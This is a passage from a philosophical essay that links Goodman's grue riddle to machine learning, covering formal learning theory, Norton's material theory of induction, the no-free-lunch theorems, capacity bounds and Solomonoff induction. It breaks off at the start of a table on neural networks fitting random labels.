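The means-ends answer is based on the gemmologist's goal. It comes from formal learning theory, which studies methods that are certain to reach the right answer eventually as data accumulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, philosophers including Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly developed it as a framework for scientific reasoning.

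Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, treats each hypothesis as an endless sequence of observations. With G for a green stone and B for a blue one, "all emeralds are green" is GGGGG…, and the grue hypothesis on which the change comes at the third stone is GGBBB…. He assumes that the true sequence is either all green or changes to blue at some stone, which could be any stone. He then sets three goals for a method:

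- It must eventually settle on the true hypothesis, whichever that is.
- No other method that meets the first goal may settle at least as soon on every sequence and sooner on some.
- Among the methods that meet the first goal, it must have the smallest worst-case number of changes of mind.

Only one method achieves all three, a result that Schulte credits to Kelly. Someone who follows this method expects all stones to be green until a blue one turns up, and then adopts the hypothesis that the change came at that stone. She changes her mind at most once. Suppose instead that after three green stones she adopts the hypothesis that the change will come at the tenth. If the tenth stone and those after it are green, she must eventually switch to "all green", or she will be wrong for ever. If a blue stone then turns up, she must change her mind again.

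This result doesn't depend on her vocabulary, because it uses only facts about which observations are compatible with which hypotheses, and translation preserves those facts. A speaker of the grue language would get the same advice, phrased as "grue until *t*, and bleen from then on". The symmetry argument therefore doesn't apply to the means-ends answer, though it applies to every syntactic rule.

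But the result depends on which sequences she considers possible. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (2001), also by Schulte, works through several versions. The table shows how many times she may have to change her mind if she always holds some hypothesis.

| Possible sequences | Starting with "all green" | Starting with a grue hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| All green, or blue from one fixed stone onwards | 1 | 1 |
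| All green, or blue from some stone onwards, the *m*th at the latest | 1 | 1 if it is the *m*th, 2 if it is earlier |
| All green, or blue from any stone onwards | 1 | 2 |
| All green, blue from one fixed stone onwards, or blue from that stone until some later one and then green for ever | 2 | 1 |

The first row is closest to Goodman's own example, which has a single time *t*, and the method does not favour green in that row. The inquirer could wait until *t* and never have to change her mind, but she would then settle on the truth later than she could have. Green has a unique advantage in the third row because no number of green stones could prove that all are green, while she would see any change to blue.

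The last row reverses the advice. David Chart made this objection using sequences that change to blue and later change back. If she starts with "all green", she may have to switch to "blue from then on" and then switch again when the stones turn green again. If she starts with the grue hypothesis, one switch is always enough. Schulte replies in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously* that Chart's construction is correct, but that the question of what the evidence supports is incomplete unless it specifies which hypotheses are under consideration. He doesn't claim to solve the separate problem of which hypotheses deserve consideration.

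The set of possible sequences has the same role as the hypothesis class of a learning algorithm, and the gemmologist's stones give her no basis for choosing it. When the method recommends "all green", it follows only that a person with these goals, who is right about what could happen, has no better method, and not that tomorrow's stone is likely to be green. Steel (2009), in *Testability and Ockham's Razor*, connects this approach with statistical learning theory, which studies how well success on a random sample carries over to new cases, and argues that the two converge in their treatment of the riddle.

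### Norton's local facts

Norton thinks the search for general rules of induction is the mistake. According to his material theory of induction, no scheme of inductive inference holds in every domain. A fact about the domain licenses each induction, so we cannot judge an induction by its form alone.

Gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including colour. This fact justifies inferring that all emeralds are green from the observation that some are. No such fact holds for grue, so nothing justifies the corresponding inference. Goodman's example of copper and third sons works the same way, because samples of copper share their electrical properties but men in a room don't generally share their birth order.

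The gemmologist can ask how anyone knows that gems of one type share a colour. Norton replies that this knowledge rests on further inductions in gemmology and chemistry, each with its own local facts. This is the regress of particular assumptions discussed earlier. Scorzato agrees that inductions rest on local assumptions, but objects that Norton's theory doesn't identify the assumptions scientists leave unstated.

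Goodman's symmetry suggests a stronger objection. A speaker of the grue language could claim that gems of one type generally have the same *grue-colour*, and could restate every other supporting fact in the same way. If she restated all of science this way, no scientific fact would support green over grue.

Norton accepts that in such a case no account of induction could favour green, but he denies that this would be a failure. If two descriptions match sentence for sentence and no outside fact distinguishes them, we have good reason to think that they describe the same situation. Physics has many examples, such as two observers who move steadily past each other. Both can describe all physical processes by the same laws, and no evidence could show which of them is really at rest. To insist that one of them is, we would have to assume a fact that the theory cannot express.

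Norton illustrates a complete rewriting of science with an old thought experiment in which everything doubles in size overnight. In his version, all lengths and durations double and all masses halve. The speed of light is a length divided by a time, so its numerical value stays the same (2/2 = 1). Planck's constant has the units of mass times length squared divided by time, so its value also stays the same (½ × 4 / 2 = 1). The gravitational constant would become four times as large, which would reveal the change, so Norton imagines a world without gravity, where no measurement could detect it.

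In the expanded world, light that had a frequency of 550 terahertz (green) has a frequency of 275 terahertz (infrared). We can therefore define "green#" to apply to emeralds that reflect light at 550 terahertz before the expansion and 275 after it. This definition resembles that of "grue", but every clock, prism and colour chart has changed as well, so a person measuring the light with them still gets 550. "All emeralds are green" in the ordinary description and "all emeralds are green#" in the expanded one describe the same stones behaving in the same way. The two claims do not conflict, and a hundred green emeralds support both equally.

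Symmetry can also come from removing facts. Norton imagines emeralds in the form of carved hands or plain spheres. A stone is "reft-handed" if it is examined before *t* and right-handed, or not examined before *t* and left-handed. In our world, a glove that fits one right-handed stone fits every right-handed stone but not every reft-handed one. If each stone instead existed in a separate space, so that nobody could carry a glove between them, and no law of nature distinguished left from right, there would be no fact about whether stones in different spaces had the same handedness. "All are right-handed" and "all are reft-handed" would then both mean only that no stone is a sphere.

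So either the symmetry is complete, and there is nothing to choose between, or some fact breaks it, and an account of induction can use that fact. The riddle then refutes only accounts that cannot use such facts, mainly the unrestricted rule that "some As are B" always confirms "all As are B".

The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second half achieves less than it may seem to. A green stone and a blue stone do differ in the ordinary world, but the gemmologist has to make her prediction before *t*. The fact that gems of one type share a colour helps her only if it also covers unexamined stones, and her observations so far do not entail that it does. Norton acknowledges this, since he assigns the question of how well accounts of induction use such facts to the *old* problem of how patterns continue. He removes a reason for thinking that every account must fail, but he does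 not show that the observations alone favour green.

### Measurement and short assumptions

Scorzato tries to break the symmetry between green and grue with a fact about measurement. A direct measurement gives a value and a single connected range of error around it. A thermometer may show 20 degrees, give or take one, but one reading cannot mean "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose the gemmologist examines a green stone so close to *t* that her clock cannot show whether *t* has passed. Her result is one connected region in terms of colour and time, but two separate regions in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if *t* has not passed and bleen if it has. She can still find out whether things are grue through colour and time, but she cannot measure it directly with the same precision.

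The difference also matters long after *t*. If she finds a drawer of green emeralds with no record of when anyone first examined them, she can see that they are green but cannot tell which are grue.

This condition on measurement is not enough, because science also uses quantities that nobody can measure, and because a crude law with many exceptions can consist entirely of measurable terms. Scorzato therefore adds that, between equally accurate theories, we should prefer the one whose assumptions are shorter when each theory is in its shortest equivalent form. Two formulations count as equivalent only if the same quantities are measurable in both, with the same precision. This stops anyone from shortening a theory just by inventing a symbol for all of it. The grue hypothesis is at a disadvantage because it needs an extra step to define "grue" from what we can measure.

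One of his examples is the joke that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. To maintain this, one has to assume that people rarely lie, but that those who say they have lived in Bielefeld always do. We could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everybody except those who say they have lived there, and assuming that Ξ-people rarely lie. But then any study of people, on any subject, would have to record whether its participants had claimed to have lived in Bielefeld.

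Tamara's sensor is a challenge to this answer. If people had instruments that responded directly to grue, the range of error might be connected when stated in terms of grue and split when stated in terms of green. Scorzato would presumably reply that people can invent a predicate at will but cannot so easily build an instrument for it. So the answer depends on what people can in fact measure. Scorzato adopts the preference for short assumptions as a working hypothesis, tests it against cases where scientists agree on which theory to choose, and invites counterexamples. He doesn't claim that short assumptions are more likely to be true.

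### Whether any answer needs only the data

| Answer | What it adds to the observations | Kind of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Which predicates people have projected | A fact about inquirers |
| Natural kinds | Which groupings reflect real similarities | A fact about the world |
| Jackson's condition | The stones would have had the same colour unexamined | A fact about the world |
| Prior probabilities | How probable each hypothesis was beforehand | A fact about the inquirer |
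| Fewest changes of mind | Which sequences are possible, and what a method should achieve | An assumption about the world, and a goal |
| Material theory | Gems of one type share their colour | A local fact about the world |
| Measurement and short assumptions | What people can measure directly, and a preference for brevity | A fact about inquirers and their instruments, and a goal |

Several of these answers can be combined. For example, a Bayesian who gives grue a low prior because she knows some chemistry is using the kind of fact that the material theory requires. The gemmologist can discover her own priors, or which words people use, without knowing anything about unexamined stones, but for that reason these facts give her no assurance about their colour. The fact that gems of one type share a colour would give her that assurance, but she can know it only by induction. She needs no evidence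 to adopt a goal, but it gives her no guidance until she decides what could happen.

Every answer relies on something besides the data, and changing that addition can change the recommendation even when the hundred reports stay the same. A different history of language would entrench "grue", a different prior would favour it, and Chart's set of sequences makes it the better conjecture.

Entrenchment comes closest to being an exception when the data are a large collection of text. If the collection is read as a record, it could entail that people have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", which is the fact Goodman's rule needs. But it would not entail the rule itself, that we should make predictions using the words people have used in past predictions.

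## The no-free-lunch theorems: data alone favour no prediction

Each answer to Goodman's riddle added something to the gemmologist's observations. When there are finitely many inputs and outputs, a short counting argument shows that any answer must do so. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning build on this argument, and researchers disagree about how much they prove beyond it.

### Counting the functions that fit

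Suppose a function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and we have observed its outputs at m of them without error. A function that fits these observations must match the m observed outputs, but it can have any of the k outputs at each of the other n − m inputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. If we also fix the output at one unseen input, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the functions that fit have that output there. This number is the same whichever output we fix.

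The learner with three attributes was a small case of this, with n = 8, k = 2 and m = 4. Sixteen labellings fitted its examples, and each unseen input was positive in eight of them. With more examples, fewer labellings would have fitted, but they would still have split evenly on every input that remained unseen.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the result in this form in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, and note that it applies to every algorithm that depends only on the training data. Such an algorithm cannot distinguish between the functions that fit, because they all produce the same data.

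Engineers usually check a trained model on labelled examples that they held back from training. Passing this test does not favour any prediction about other inputs. Suppose someone draws functions at random from those that fit the training data until one also fits the test examples. The test examples then act as more training data, because the result is a random choice from the functions that fit both sets. Its outputs at all other inputs are as random as before.

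### A line and a cubic

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value at 0. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But the data also fit

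f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so f₂ predicts 9.

Learning theory recommends choosing from a small hypothesis class, because a good fit within a small class is less likely to be luck. The function f₂ is a cubic, and there are so many cubics that one of them was bound to fit three examples. But f₂ also belongs to a class exactly as small as the class of straight lines.

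| Class | Form of its members | Size | Members that fit | Prediction at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cubics or simpler | a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x + a₀ | 130,321 | 19 | Each value from 0 to 18, once |
| Straight lines | a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| Cubics that start like f₂ | x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 9 |

The two small classes even have the same record of successful prediction. In each, the first two examples rule out all but one function, and that function correctly predicts the third.

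The last class looks like cheating because its first two terms come from f₂, which someone built to fit these examples. Ebtekar and colleagues admit this, but ask why a reader who doesn't know how they chose the class should find it more contrived than the straight lines. They later answer that anyone can write an algorithm that picks f₁ after the first example, but nobody could single out f₂ before seeing all three without building equivalent information into the algorithm. However, the three examples do not entail that the target function is one that people could identify in advance.

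The cubic has the same role as grue. The product in f₂ is zero only at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ on every observed input and disagrees with it on every unobserved one. As with the toy model, someone who measured the output minus that product would have the same data, but for her the cubics in the last class would be straight lines, and vice versa.

Preferring low-degree polynomials would mean choosing f₁, but it is not a good general rule. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it fails badly for the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

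### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this balance into a claim about algorithms. A learning algorithm, in his sense, takes a set of labelled examples and returns a guess at the whole target function. He counts its errors only on inputs outside the training set, since any algorithm can memorise the rest. If every target function is equally probable, then for any training set d and any two algorithms A and B,

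expected error of A given d = expected error of B given d.

When there are two labels, both expected errors are 1/2. The result holds when every wrong guess counts as equally bad, but not for every way of measuring error. For example, suppose the outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18 and the error is the squared distance from the true output. Always guessing 9 then gives an average error of 30 and always guessing 0 gives 111, but this difference does not come from the data.

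Sterkenburg and Grünwald show how the errors even out in an example with three breakfasts of oatmeal. Each morning an algorithm predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it tasted on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. The table compares two of the algorithms. Both predict T on the first day. After that, one predicts a repeat of the day before and the other predicts a change.

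| History | Errors when predicting a repeat | Errors when predicting a change |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each column has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. The same is true of the other 126 algorithms. For any algorithm and any set of days, exactly one history makes the algorithm right on those days and wrong on the others. The eight histories therefore match the eight patterns of success and failure one to one.

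Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". He illustrated this with cross-validation, a standard way of choosing among learning algorithms. It repeatedly trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation does the same but picks the one with the most errors. By the theorem, the two perform equally well on average over all targets.

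### Whether the average means anything

The obvious objection is that nobody thinks all targets are equally probable. The prior that gives them equal weight is the one under which, after a hundred green emeralds, the next still had a probability of 1/2 of being green. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who say that such a prior defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is unsurprising that all learning algorithms do equally well there. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher whom they also cite, adds that this prior is strongly biased. Someone who extends it to infinite sequences is certain in advance that each label will turn up half the time in the long run, and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

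Wolpert answered in 1996 that if we consider all possible priors instead of all possible targets, as many favour algorithm A as favour algorithm B, so the uniform prior is the average case rather than an unusual one. He also held that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the true prior suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over priors requires a further weighting, which is open to the same objection. They think Wolpert must justify the uniform distribution, or explain why there should be any true distribution over possible targets at all.

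In later work Wolpert puts less weight on the uniform distribution. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls it a tool for proving other results and denies that he is recommending it. He emphasises that an algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all targets, of each target's probability times the algorithm's performance on it. An algorithm therefore does well if it does well on the probable targets. Its description does not identify those targets, so it has no formal justification without an argument about them. He applies this to cross-validation as well. Almost every other bias in machine learning has critics, but nobody disputes cross-validation, although its bias is very hard to express as a prior.

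This later claim is much easier to defend, and it doesn't need an average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a similar one, that every algorithm that uses only data performs badly in some situation where another such algorithm performs well. In the table, predicting a change is perfect for TNT, while predicting a repeat fails twice. So no such algorithm is best everywhere, but this does not make them all equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot (2021) on predicting infinite sequences, where for every algorithm there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in others.

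### Algorithms that take a model as an input

The theorems treat a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard algorithms also take a model as input, in the form of a hypothesis class or a prior. We can determine mathematically whether such an algorithm makes good use of its model.

Their clearest example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function in the class F that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from some distribution, and the test cases come from the same one. Then the expected error rate of the chosen function exceeds that of the best function in F by at most

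√(log |F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class and the logarithm is natural. With 361 functions and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.054. The bound holds for any distribution. The opposite method, which picks the function with the *most* training errors, comes equally close to the worst function in the class. There is a similar guarantee for a simple form of cross-validation. Choosing among 100 algorithms on the basis of 10,000 examples costs at most about two percentage points of error, compared with training the best of them on half the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore think it is absurd to call these methods no better justified than their opposites.

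These guarantees hold even under the uniform prior, which seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem. Wolpert attributes this to learning theorists counting errors on all inputs, including those in the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this rarely makes much difference. With 40 yes-or-no attributes, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, including the training inputs changes the error rate by less than about one in a million. They argue instead that under the uniform prior, the best and worst functions in the class both have error rates close to 1/2, so a method that finds the best function and one that finds the worst do equally well.

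The reply succeeds against the claim that no algorithm is better justified than any other. But the guarantee depends only on the size of the class, so it is the same for the straight lines and for the cubics that start like f₂. The guarantee is that the method will do nearly as well as the best function in the class, but the data do not entail that this function is any good. The assumption that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases is also unproved, and it plays much of the role that Hume gave to the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying such assumptions leads to a regress, which soon leaves machine learning and becomes the ordinary problem of induction.

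They also acknowledge that deep learning fits their account less well. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so its hypothesis class excludes very little. Many settings of its parameters fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure tends to favour some of them. The bias is therefore partly in the procedure, and nobody has written it down as a separate input that one could examine.

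Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) reply to the theorems empirically in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, which would almost certainly be impossible if the labels were uniformly random. This is strong evidence that the labels weren't drawn from a uniform distribution. The counting result still holds, because regular labels in the dataset are compatible with any labels outside it.

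### Hume's problem or Goodman's

Wolpert (2012), in *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean*, says that, loosely speaking, the original theorems formalise worries about induction that go back to Hume. Other computer scientists have said much the same. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems formalise Goodman's riddle rather than Hume's problem.

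Lauc's evidence is how the proof works. For every target C on which a learner does better than chance, another target C′ has the same labels on the training data and the opposite labels everywhere else. The learner gives the same answers in both cases, so whatever it gains on C it loses on C′. Goodman constructed grue from green in the same way. Lauc also thinks the conclusions match. He reads the theorems as implying that we can learn *anything* from the data, rather than nothing, and Goodman made the same complaint about formal rules of confirmation.

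He notes one large difference: Goodman gave a single example, whereas the theorems cover all learners and all targets. To remove it, he restates the riddle as a claim that any inductive method's predictions are right half the time on average over all possible languages. This claim holds only if the set of languages is symmetric enough that every predicate like "green" has a counterpart like "grue", and he points out that only a tiny fraction of the possible sets have this symmetry.

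Sterkenburg and Grünwald see a closer connection with Hume. They compare the theorems to the half of his argument that says we can suppose without contradiction that induction fails. The theorems do not cover the other half, that an appeal to experience would be circular. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats Goodman as sharpening Hume's point, since both say that induction relies on a choice it cannot justify.

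Lauc seems right about the proof, but the theorems would still apply if someone solved Goodman's riddle and could state exactly which predicates people are right to project. A program that projected only those predicates would still be a function from data to predictions, so it would still fail on some targets where another program succeeded. We would then face Hume's question of whether the program will do well on the actual target.

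### Learning the bias from experience

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting result also applies, without change, to meta-learning, in which an algorithm learns its bias from earlier problems. Suppose there are N problems, each with a target function from n inputs to k outputs. We can number the possible functions from 1 to kⁿ. The whole series of problems is then a single function from a problem's position to its target's number. Even if a learner has seen the first m targets in full, each of the kⁿ functions is the next target in equally many of the series that fit those targets. This is true even after the fifty conjunctions in a row in the earlier example.

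Wolpert illustrates the same point with two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's have beaten Jones's on most problems so far. One observer predicts that Smith's will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones's will win instead. Each observer is a learning algorithm whose training data are the past contests, so by the theorem as many possible worlds favour the second observer as the first. This holds even if Jones's algorithms only search at random.

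Schurz proposes to avoid assuming a prior over worlds by keeping score of all the prediction methods one has access to and relying more on those that have done well. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. If someone averages the probabilities of ten forecasters, starting with equal weights and updating the weights by each forecaster's success, the probability she gives to the whole sequence of events is at least a tenth of what the best forecaster gave it, whatever the sequence. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that such "free lunches" exist and says they depend on how the errors of different algorithms are correlated, not on their averages. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, insists that his method is not tied to any particular prior. The guarantee supports him on this,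 but it only compares her with the forecasters she has, so it doesn't assure her of beating chance if none of them does.

Quine thought that natural selection had fitted our sense of similarity to nature. Ebtekar and colleagues test whether selection can supply a bias without starting from one. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born to compute some function modulo 19. Each day brings one input x, and only the creatures whose function returns x survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors fit the data. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of these survivors gets through the fourth day, the same proportion as on each earlier day. Selection has removed the creatures that were wrong about the first three inputs, but the rest are no better at predicting the fourth.

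A small initial bias changes this greatly. Suppose that one creature in a thousand computes f₁ and the others are spread evenly as before. After three days, about 87 per cent of the survivors compute f₁, and about 88 per cent of all survivors live through the fourth day. If that one in a thousand had computed f₂ instead, its descendants would have been just as common after three days, but they would all have died on the fourth. Fewer than one in a hundred of the three-day survivors would then have lived through the fourth day, which is worse than with no bias.

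Ebtekar and colleagues think that a real population would not have started out uniform, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones. This could explain how living things acquired a useful bias. This explanation relies on a fact about chemistry that held before selection began. The record of which members survived the first three days does not entail that the same bias will suit the fourth.

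## Simplicity as the missing ingredient

Most people asked to choose between the straight line and the cubic, or between green and grue, say they prefer the simpler hypothesis. This preference is called Occam's razor. A learner would need no other bias if simpler hypotheses provably predicted better and if we could recognise them without looking at any data. Statistical learning theory does contain a proof about simplicity, but it concerns the simplicity of a hypothesis class, not of the individual hypotheses in it.

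### Simple classes

Suppose we draw the training cases independently from one fixed distribution D, and later cases come from D too. The true error of a function h, written L_D(h), is the probability that it mislabels a new case. Its training error, L_S(h), is the share of the sample S that it mislabels. For a function chosen in advance, the law of large numbers makes the two errors close once the sample is large. But a learner chooses after seeing the sample, and among very many functions some will fit by luck. Theorists therefore ask for uniform convergence, which means that the two errors are close for every function in the class H at once:

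P(for every h in H, |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample gives every function in the class a training error within ε of its true error. A class has the property if, for any ε and δ above zero, a single sample size is large enough for every distribution D. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" bound.

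Whether a class has uniform convergence depends on its capacity, which measures how flexibly it can fit data. For yes-or-no labels, the standard measure is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose we plot stones by weight and brightness, and each function labels the stones on one side of a straight line positive and the rest negative. Three stones that don't lie on a line can receive all eight labellings. With four stones, some labelling always fails. If they form a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The capacity is therefore 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its capacity is finite, and the bound is tighter when the capacity is smaller.

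Capacity is different from the number of parameters. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) mentions the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but infinite capacity, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labels on sets of inputs of any size.

Training error and true error can be close to each other while both are large. The true error of the function the learner chooses is the true error of the best function in the class plus the extra error from not choosing that function. Enlarging the class can only lower the first part, but it tends to raise the second. If the class is too small, the learner underfits because even the best function is poor, and if it is too large, the learner overfits by picking up accidents of the sample. Structural risk minimisation is one compromise. It orders classes by increasing capacity and chooses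 the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of the first class containing the function. The rule thus accepts a somewhat worse fit to the training data in return for simplicity.

Sterkenburg builds a means-ends argument for Occam's razor on these results. If we want a guarantee that training error indicates true error and that the chosen function is close to the best available, we have to use a class of finite capacity. A class too rich for that can still give a weaker guarantee, which varies from one subclass to another, but only if we trade fit for simplicity. Either guarantee therefore requires a preference for simplicity. Unlike most defences of Occam's razor, this argument doesn't end up assuming that the truth is simple.

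The argument supports choosing a small class, however contrived its members. A class whose only member is "all emeralds are grue" is as simple as a class can be. Sterkenburg also warns against reading too much into the number 1 − δ. It is the probability, before sampling, that a sample will behave well, not the probability that the function we chose after seeing a particular sample is good. Concluding that the function is probably good takes a further step of reasoning, so even with the assumption about D as an extra premise, the data do not entail that the true error is low.

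### Weighting every program

Preferring the line to the cubic requires a measure of simplicity for single hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using the length of a computer program as this measure. The programs are written in bits in a fixed universal programming language, meaning one that can imitate every other. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 30-bit program gets about one billionth. This weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

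For a sequence x of observed bits, let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Only programs whose output matches the observations contribute, each in proportion to its weight. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that this respects both Occam's razor and Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations.

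Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the guarantee that makes the method attractive. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened loses −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and nothing for certainty. Suppose a rival predictor μ has a program of ℓ bits. The mixture includes μ with weight 2^−ℓ, so M(x) is at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that μ gives to x. Taking logarithms,

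loss of M on x − loss of μ on x ≤ ℓ.

This holds for every sequence of any length, with no assumption about its source. If a 100-bit program prints the true sequence, the mixture can give the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times in total. The bound extends the guarantee for averaging ten forecasters to infinitely many forecasters with unequal starting weights. It has the same limitation, since even the best program may predict badly.

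Program length depends on the language, which brings back Goodman's riddle. Suppose that "print green for ever" takes 10 bits and "print green for 100 stones and blue from then on" takes 30. After a hundred green stones, the first program has about a million times the weight of the second. In a language that has a short command for the second sequence but needs a longer program for the first, the second has more weight.

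Defenders reply that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. Any universal language can run programs written in another by using an interpreter of fixed length, so the lengths of the shortest programs for a sequence in the two languages differ by at most a constant. But that constant can be arbitrarily large. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, for sequences of any given length, a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way. The gemmologist has only a hundred stones, and some universal language will make her expect a blue one next. Sterkenburg also notes that for any two of these priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

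He also doubts that simplicity has anything to do with the guarantee. The proof that the method succeeds in the long run requires only that every program have some positive weight. If we assigned the weights by another computable rule, without regard to length, a program with weight w would get the bound log₂(1/w) instead of ℓ, and we could obtain the same family of predictors.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

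Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because it requires the total weight of all programs that will eventually print the observed sequence, and no procedure can determine whether every given program will do so. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap shows that better mathematics would not remove this difficulty.

Putnam wanted a universal predictor to be computable and to eventually predict every computable sequence correctly, but no predictor can do both. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it by calculating, at each step, the probabilities the predictor gives to the two possible next bits and choosing a bit to which it gives at most 1/2. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, so it fails the second requirement.

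We can try this on Carnap's rule with λ = 2. Before any stones, green and blue both have probability 1/2, so we can choose either, and we let the first stone be green. The rule now gives green probability 2/3, so we make the next stone blue. That brings both colours back to 1/2, and we choose green again. Continuing this way produces the alternating sequence that Carnap's rule could never learn. A different rule might learn this sequence easily, but it will fail to learn some other sequence.

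Solomonoff's predictor meets the second requirement but not the first. In the version that Leonid Levin made rigorous, each M(x) can be approximated from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and Sterkenburg proves that predictions cannot be approximated from below in the same way. Their approximations do converge, but they can move away from the correct value before returning to it, and nobody can tell how close they are. To make a prediction, a forecaster must stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting method is computable, so Putnam's construction applies to it.

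Solomonoff prediction depends on the choice of language and is not computable. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth argues that these two problems make each other worse. Defenders answer the first by saying that different languages lead to the same predictions in the long run, and the second by saying that we can use computable approximations. But no computable approximation behaves in the long run as Solomonoff prediction does, so anyone who relies on an approximation can no longer use the first answer.

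### Length relative to what the learner can access

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute measure of simplicity. Any prior favours short descriptions in *some* code, since one can always give the shortest codewords to whatever the prior makes most probable. They respond by measuring length relative to the learner's "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can look up. *Hamlet* is a long text, but someone with an internet connection can identify it with a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

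Formally, they give Solomonoff's computer a second input q, which holds all this information and which every program may read. Call the resulting mixture M^q. If the learner has access to other programming languages, q contains interpreters for them, so starting from an unsuitable language does little harm. For any rival predictor with code p, and any data x, they prove that

loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I(p : x) + c.

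Here I(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to p, on top of q, improves the prediction of x, and c depends only on the basic computer. A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. A program with next year's football results written into it could do so. A program with an endless supply of random digits could not, although the older bound, which depends on the rival's length, would allow it an unlimited advantage. (They add that no small program can create such information, even with the help of random bits.)

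This improves on an arbitrary choice of language, because what a learner can look up is a fact about the learner. But Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure M^q will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. The contents of q may also mislead the learner. If the gemmologist's whole library described stones as grue and bleen, the blue continuation would have the shorter description.

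The phrase "information about the data" can also mislead, because x includes results that nobody has seen yet. If tomorrow's emeralds turn out blue, a predictor that predicted this had information about x in the defined sense, even if its author was guessing. So the theorem bounds how much a lucky rival can gain, but the gemmologist can't use it this evening to work out which rivals are lucky.

The theorem does not account for time or memory, and M^q is as incomputable as the original. Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg thinks such descriptions have little content, because for any computable method one can define a universal language in which that method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. He would rather engineers ask what bias their method has and what kind of data it suits.

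### Networks that can fit anything

Neural networks brought the question of simplicity back into machine learning because their success did not fit the theory of capacity. In the best-known experiment, from 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a standard set of images whose labels they had replaced with random ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise the result.

| Labels | Training error | Error on new images |
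|---|---|---|
| Original | Low | Low |
| Random | Low | High |

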